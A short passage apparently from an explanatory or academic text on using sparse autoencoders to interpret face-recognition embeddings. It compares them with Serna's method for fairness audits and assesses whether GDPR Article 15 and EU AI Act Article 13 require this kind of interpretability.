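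Peng and colleagues list fairness audits among the most promising uses of SAEs, because an auditor may not know which groups to check. In face recognition, however, Serna's simpler method already finds groups with high false match rates by looking for templates that point in similar directions. An SAE would be useful here if it led auditors to affected groups that Serna's method misses. With either method, auditors would still need to confirm the result by measuring error rates on labelled photographs.

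People sometimes cite European law as another reason to interpret a model's internal features. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain fully automated decisions (Article 15). The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output (Article 13). Its list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity.

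Neither law requires a developer to name the directions in an embedding, so the claim that they demand this kind of interpretability is overstated. Article 13 also requires information that needs no SAE, including the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A list of latents could supplement that information, but it would mislead the person it is meant to help if it named eyeglasses as the reason for a match that depended on something else.
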